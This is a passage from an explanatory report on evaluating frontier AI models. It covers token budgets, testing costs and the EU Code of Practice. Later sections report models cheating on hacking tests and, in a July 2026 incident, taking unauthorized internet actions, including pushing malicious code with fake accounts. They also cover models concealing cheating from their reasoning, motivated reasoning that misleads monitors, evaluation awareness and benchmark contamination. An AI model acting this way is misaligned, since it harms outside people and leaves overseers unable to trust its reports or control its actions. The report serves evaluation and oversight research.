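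Either pattern would make a fixed budget understate progress. In AISI's cyber tests, the best models' 80% time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, the budget used for the trend described earlier, and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. For example, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would double about every 2.9 months on a trend 60% steeper.

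The 14-hour figure is a rough estimate. AISI earlier described the longest task in this set as taking an expert 12 hours, so the figure probably comes from extending the fitted curve beyond any task the models attempted.

A longer exercise, The Last Ones, supports the general finding. The model attacks a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues examined five models' attempts with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, stopped improving within that range, apparently because it lacked the skills. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, leveled off after completing most of the steps. The other three were still improving. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, who described this exercise in a separate 2026 study, think newer models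 use tokens more efficiently and have deeper specialist skills, as METR (2026) notes.

AISI argues that long tasks need large token budgets because the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a person would take. It bases this on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking challenges. The general pattern is plausible, but AISI's numbers are inconsistent with each other.

AISI describes a power law relating tokens to human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If the number of tokens grows as human time raised to that power, a one-hour task needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. But AISI's examples are thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's. That is roughly a thousandfold increase, which requires an exponent of about 1.7. The examples fit better if human time is a power of the number of tokens, which would allow up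 to about a 350-fold increase. AISI had not published the underlying work, so testers shouldn't use the exponent to set a budget.

Other studies suggest that the relationship depends on the task and on which tokens are counted. An agent usually rereads its earlier work in every round, so total tokens can grow faster than the number of rounds. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested 27 models on 191 tasks and found that tokens typically rose in proportion to the number of rounds to the power 1.67. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) counted only the tokens that GPT-5.4 generated while solving mathematical programming problems. These rose in proportion to human time to the power 0.64, so a problem that took people 60 times as long needed only about 14 times as many tokens. This result excludes problems that the model failed more than half the time.

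### Choosing budgets and reading the curve

Testers can start by considering who will use the model and how much they can spend. In a test of hacking ability, an ordinary subscriber's usage limit might allow 2 million tokens for a task, while a criminal group might be willing to pay $1,000 to break into one company. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost less than $60 each, so $1,000 would buy at least 16 of them. McFadyen and colleagues point out that both low and high budgets are useful. Low budgets show how many people could use a capability, and high ones show what a well-funded attacker could do.

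It makes sense to space the budgets between these ends by multiples, such as 2, 10, 50 and 250 million tokens, because scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the budget. Each task needs several runs at every budget. The agent software also needs some work, since a large budget is wasted if the agent can't use its tools or keep a record of what it has done. METR found with o1-preview that a small adaptation can matter a lot.

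Testers can plot a model's score against its token budget from one set of long runs if they record when each run succeeded. But METR warns that this isn't the same as separate runs at each budget, because someone who expects to work for a week may start differently from someone who expects to work for a day. A score read off at 2 million tokens in a 250-million-token run may therefore understate what the model could do if it were told it had only 2 million. METR recommends telling the model its budget, but is unsure how large the effect is. A few separate short runs would help measure it.

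The testers can then plot the scores and check whether the curve has leveled off. They should also look at how the failed runs ended. If many ran out of tokens, the score is only a lower limit. If the model kept repeating itself or gave up, more tokens alone probably won't help, though separate attempts or better agent software might.

A single score is enough when the curve is flat across the budgets that users can afford, and METR shares this view. Otherwise, a report should show the whole curve and state that the tests didn't reach the model's limit. It should also give the number of runs, the limits on time and steps, the number of answers allowed, the feedback, the agent software and the cost.

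Few published results include this much detail. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources on the benchmarks they used, including developers' announcements, system cards and leaderboards. Of these, 42 (69%) omitted the token budget, and 46% omitted the number of answers the model could submit.

METR's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models is a better example. METR reported a limit of 8 million tokens per run for the two versions of DeepSeek-R1 and 2 million for the other models. It expected that only one model would have benefited substantially from more. It also disclosed that it had spent only about one working day eliciting each model's abilities, which lets readers judge how much the test might have missed.

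### What the tests cost

AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average at a limit of 50 million tokens. Five runs at each of its 71 hacking challenges would therefore cost around $3,550 per model. That is trivial for a leading developer, but it adds up for a university group comparing a dozen models under several conditions.

Longer tasks cost far more to test. AISI reports that one recent model got further than earlier models on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models recreate existing software, but needed as many as 1 billion tokens. At $60 per 50 million tokens, a run of that length would cost $1,200, and five runs on each of 100 such tasks would cost $600,000.

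Failed runs account for much of the cost, because a run can stop as soon as it succeeds but may otherwise continue to the limit. In *Beyond Task Success*, a typical model's failed runs took about twice as many rounds as its successful ones, and failed runs used a disproportionate share of every model's tokens.

Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 runs at a small budget cost $100 and 4 succeed, or $25 per success. At a medium budget, the 100 runs cost $300 and 30 succeed, or $10 per success. At a large budget, they cost $800 and 40 succeed, or $20 per success. AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, here the medium one, to avoid paying for runs that have already gone wrong.

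This is a good way to estimate what an attacker who wants many cheap successes would do, but a poor way to find the limit of a model's ability, since the large budget in the example produced ten more successes. An attacker with one valuable target will care far more about getting in than about whether the attempt costs $10 or $20.

Smaller tests can supply some of the missing information. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. Those runs used at most 20 million tokens in total. The full evaluation, with five runs at each of 107 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, could use about 27 billion.

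But new models also solved new tasks, and low-budget results predicted poorly which ones. Short runs can show that a model is better than the last one, but can't rule out that it has gained a dangerous capability. A sensible compromise would be to run short tests on everything and save the largest budgets for tasks that would affect a safety decision. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that more compute no longer lets a model solve new tasks. It is also developing ways to forecast high-budget results from low-budget runs.

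### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's guidance for developers already covers inference compute. On 10 July 2025 the Commission released a Code of Practice explaining how developers can evaluate models with systemic risk, as the AI Act requires. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The underlying duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

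Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) recognize that a risk assessment should account for the computing resources a model can foreseeably use at inference time. They must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the EU market and run lighter tests at chosen "trigger points" throughout its life. The Code lists inference compute as one possible basis for these points. A company could commit to retesting a model whenever it greatly increases the amount of reasoning available to customers, which would help keep its safety results current.

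The Code's appendix on evaluations affects the choice of budget more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes it as requiring at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, with adapting inference compute as one example. A company would have trouble defending a single test at 2 million tokens if its customers could easily buy 50 million. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model and must publish summaries of their results.

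The Code asks for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, so it doesn't demand unlimited testing. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes three criteria for judging proportionality, suggested by staff of the EU's AI Office and Joint Research Centre. An evaluation should provide enough information about a specific risk, there should be no less burdensome way to get comparable information, and the information should justify the burden. A 10-million-token run on HealthBench would fail the second criterion, because 16,000 tokens give almost the same score. A 50-million-token run on AISI's hacking challenges would be easier to justify, because models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

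## Cheating, evaluation awareness and other threats to valid results

A model with more tokens has more time both to solve a task honestly and to look for a way around it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study AISI published in July 2026, reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined tried to cheat in AISI's own hacking tests.

### Cheating on hacking tests

In these tests a model has to break into a simulated system and find a "flag", a hidden string of characters. The rules limit what it may attack. AISI defined cheating as using an out-of-scope or forbidden action as a shortcut to the goal. Without being prompted by AISI, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for answers.

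GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's chart shows that these are percentages of runs, so a run with several attempts counts once. With 475 runs per model, chance alone could shift a rate by two or three points, so the three OpenAI models are hard to rank, though the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks training methods matter more.

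Cheating inflates a score because the scoring program usually checks only the result. Suppose a model finds the flag by solving the intended problem in 40 of 100 runs and takes it from the testing software in 10 others. The program reports a 50% success rate, when the rate for the intended problem is 40%.

Scores are hard to correct for cheating afterwards, which is why METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so widely. Scoring a cheating run as either a success or a failure means assuming whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Discarding such runs removes the tasks on which the model cheats most, which left METR with no data for GPT-5.6 Sol on several of its most informative long tasks. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a rate measured in one test may not hold in another.

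AISI had a language model read the full record of every run to look for cheating. It checked this monitor against cases that people had identified. The monitor can still miss some cases, so the published rates are lower limits. AISI staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they know of no successful cheating in those results.

Asking the models what they had done was much less reliable, because they didn't consistently admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often didn't reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cheating cases. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cases, because it decides for each action whether to reason in writing.

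### The July 2026 incident

In one case in the study, AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but it should have been a warning about containment. AISI published the study on Tuesday, 21 July, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and a more serious incident began that Saturday.

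From 25 to 28 July, models took 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source project, then used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, and the maintainer never approved it. AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

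AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. The models therefore hadn't escaped from a closed environment, and ordinary users don't get them in this form. Some runs also had faulty instructions that put the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with such instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But it also took unauthorized actions in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty ones don't fully explain its behavior.

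Containment can't depend on the model respecting its limits. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. It detected the incident through general network security because it had no system monitoring the test itself. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its testing by 1 October.

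Anthropic had a similar problem with hacking tests that an outside company built for it. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. After four incidents, Anthropic searched its past transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

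### Did the model think it was a simulation?

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this belief explained its conduct in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the run from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, using another program to simulate the internet. They also edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

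Once the summary contained about four pieces of evidence about the victim, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. All these errors favored continuing the task, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the desired conclusion influences how the model weighs the evidence. Such reasoning also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that accepts the model's explanation may not flag the attack. Anthropic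 thinks its own monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents for this reason.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked even though they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear mismatch between answers and actions when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

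### When a model recognizes the test

Järviniemi and colleagues measured how common such attacks were by giving eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges with a clearly stated target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than the target.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given when it held back | Runs in which it stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
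|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
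| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | under 10% |

Simulated tests like this can overstate or understate how badly a model would behave in real use. A model may attack more freely if it believes nothing around it is real. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can have the opposite effect if the model realizes the test is about its conduct and so behaves better.

Suppose a model recognizes a share $a$ of its runs as tests of conduct. If it misbehaves at rate $r$ in those runs and at rate $u$ in the others, the tester observes

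$$o=a\,r+(1-a)\,u$$

If a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, recognizes 90% of those runs as tests, and never misbehaves in the ones it recognizes, then $u$ is 10%. It could then misbehave ten times as often in real use as in the test.

Mythos 5's chain of thought mentioned a possible test of conduct in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The first figure could be too low, because a model can recognize a test without writing so, and the second too high, because being asked can make the model suspect a test. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of all runs. Even if it had recognized the test in 45% of runs and attacked in all of those, it would still have attacked in 27% of the others, since (60 − 45)/55 = 0.27, so evaluation awareness can't fully explain the attacks.

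The good results of later Claude models are harder to interpret because those models recognized the test much more often. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they knew they were being tested. Both explanations could be true, and these tests can't separate them.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is uncertain for a different reason. The model usually stated, correctly, that its tools' results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. But models sometimes make the same claim in real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reports signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal use. They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real, because it could wrongly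 believe the same thing in real use.

Testers can try to make simulations harder to recognize. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less spontaneous awareness of being tested than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but when asked, both models could tell tests from real use. Hacking tests are harder to disguise, because the safest ones simulate the internet instead of connecting to it, and a capable model can look for flaws in the simulation. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI tested the model in a fully simulated environment before its release. Using a simulation prevented a repeat of the July incident but made the results less certain.

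### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

A score can mislead even when the model behaves properly. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, was a standard measure of programming ability until OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions and that models had seen some of the problems and answers in training.

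The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of those but solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record. Score differences between the top models were therefore weak evidence of differences in ability.

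According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’* (2026), 35.5% of the audited problems had tests that required a particular function name the problem never mentioned. Another 18.8% had tests that checked for unrelated features. Such faulty tests favored models that remembered the official fix, because a programmer who had never seen the fix would have to guess details like the function name. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude and Gemini could reproduce some official fixes exactly.

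Other faults inflate scores. As described earlier, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. SWE-bench Verified can therefore lower a score by rejecting good work and raise it by accepting bad or memorized work, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, which draws on more varied software. Models that scored about 70% on SWE-bench Verified got about 23% on the newer benchmark's public problems. The new problems may be harder, so the drop doesn't measure memorization. OpenAI also plans to use more privately written tests. Secrecy keeps these tests out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from finding the kind of faults the audit exposed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still lists results for the old benchmark but labels it "Flawed".

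### What limited access hides

AISI couldn't include GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 in its analysis of how models reason about cheating, because it lacked full access to their reasoning. An outside tester who sees only a model's actions can still count how many times it breaks the rules and check whether it solved a task legitimately, but it is much harder to tell why a model behaved well.

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 attempted a delivery in the 100 simulated challenges, for which AISI had full access. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles and might have attacked if it had been easier. Without the chains of thought, the two models would have looked equally safe.

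Test results also depend on the model's reasoning setting. If a tester can't choose the highest effort level, a failure doesn't show that the model would also fail with more reasoning. If the tester doesn't publish the level, others can't repeat the test or compare it with their own. OpenAI gave METR the final GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without the usual safeguards, and its raw chain of thought, but the reasoning level remains undisclosed, according to a summary by Tabbit (2026).

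A short testing period limits what a clean record can prove. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each run, its chance of behaving well in all $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a $p$ of about $3/n$, the highest rate that $n$ clean runs leave plausible. Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 1% in these scenarios. Excluding a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean runs, and a product with millions of users could produce many incidents even at that rate. (The calculation treats the runs as independent, but AISI repeated each scenario three times, so the true limit is somewhat looser.)

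Testers also need time to check the runs. The cheating study alone produced 2,375 records, 475 per model, and AISI warns that pressure to keep up with fast releases may leave too little time to check them. AISI can't insist on more time because it has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

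Access was better in the investigations that followed the summer's incidents. Anthropic agreed to give METR broad access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. For the AISI incident, a few researchers at Anthropic and AISI could read the unredacted transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues considered the chains of thought crucial to understanding what had happened, although they couldn't verify that the written reasoning was accurate.

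### Whether testers can keep up

These problems may be manageable. People found the faulty software tests by examining them, and AISI's review seems to have kept successful cheating out of its published results. If cheating depends more on training than on capability, as AISI believes, developers may be able to reduce it without making models weaker. AISI and its counterparts in other countries are also developing shared methods. Their network completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

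Testers reported cheating by leading models more than a year before AISI's study, and developers still haven't trained it away. AISI expects more capable models to cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, even if they cheat no more often. Its assurance about published results covers only cheating its staff could recognize. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning but still couldn't produce a time horizon it trusted.

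Optimism about valid results is more justified for tests of capability than for tests of conduct. Given enough time, a reviewer can usually establish whether a model obtained a flag legitimately or whether a test rejected a working program, but a transcript can't show how a model would have behaved if it hadn't recognized the test. In tests where the model could continue sabotage already under way, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution with both figures because models are increasingly aware of being tested, but that awareness gives more reason to doubt the zero than the 7%.
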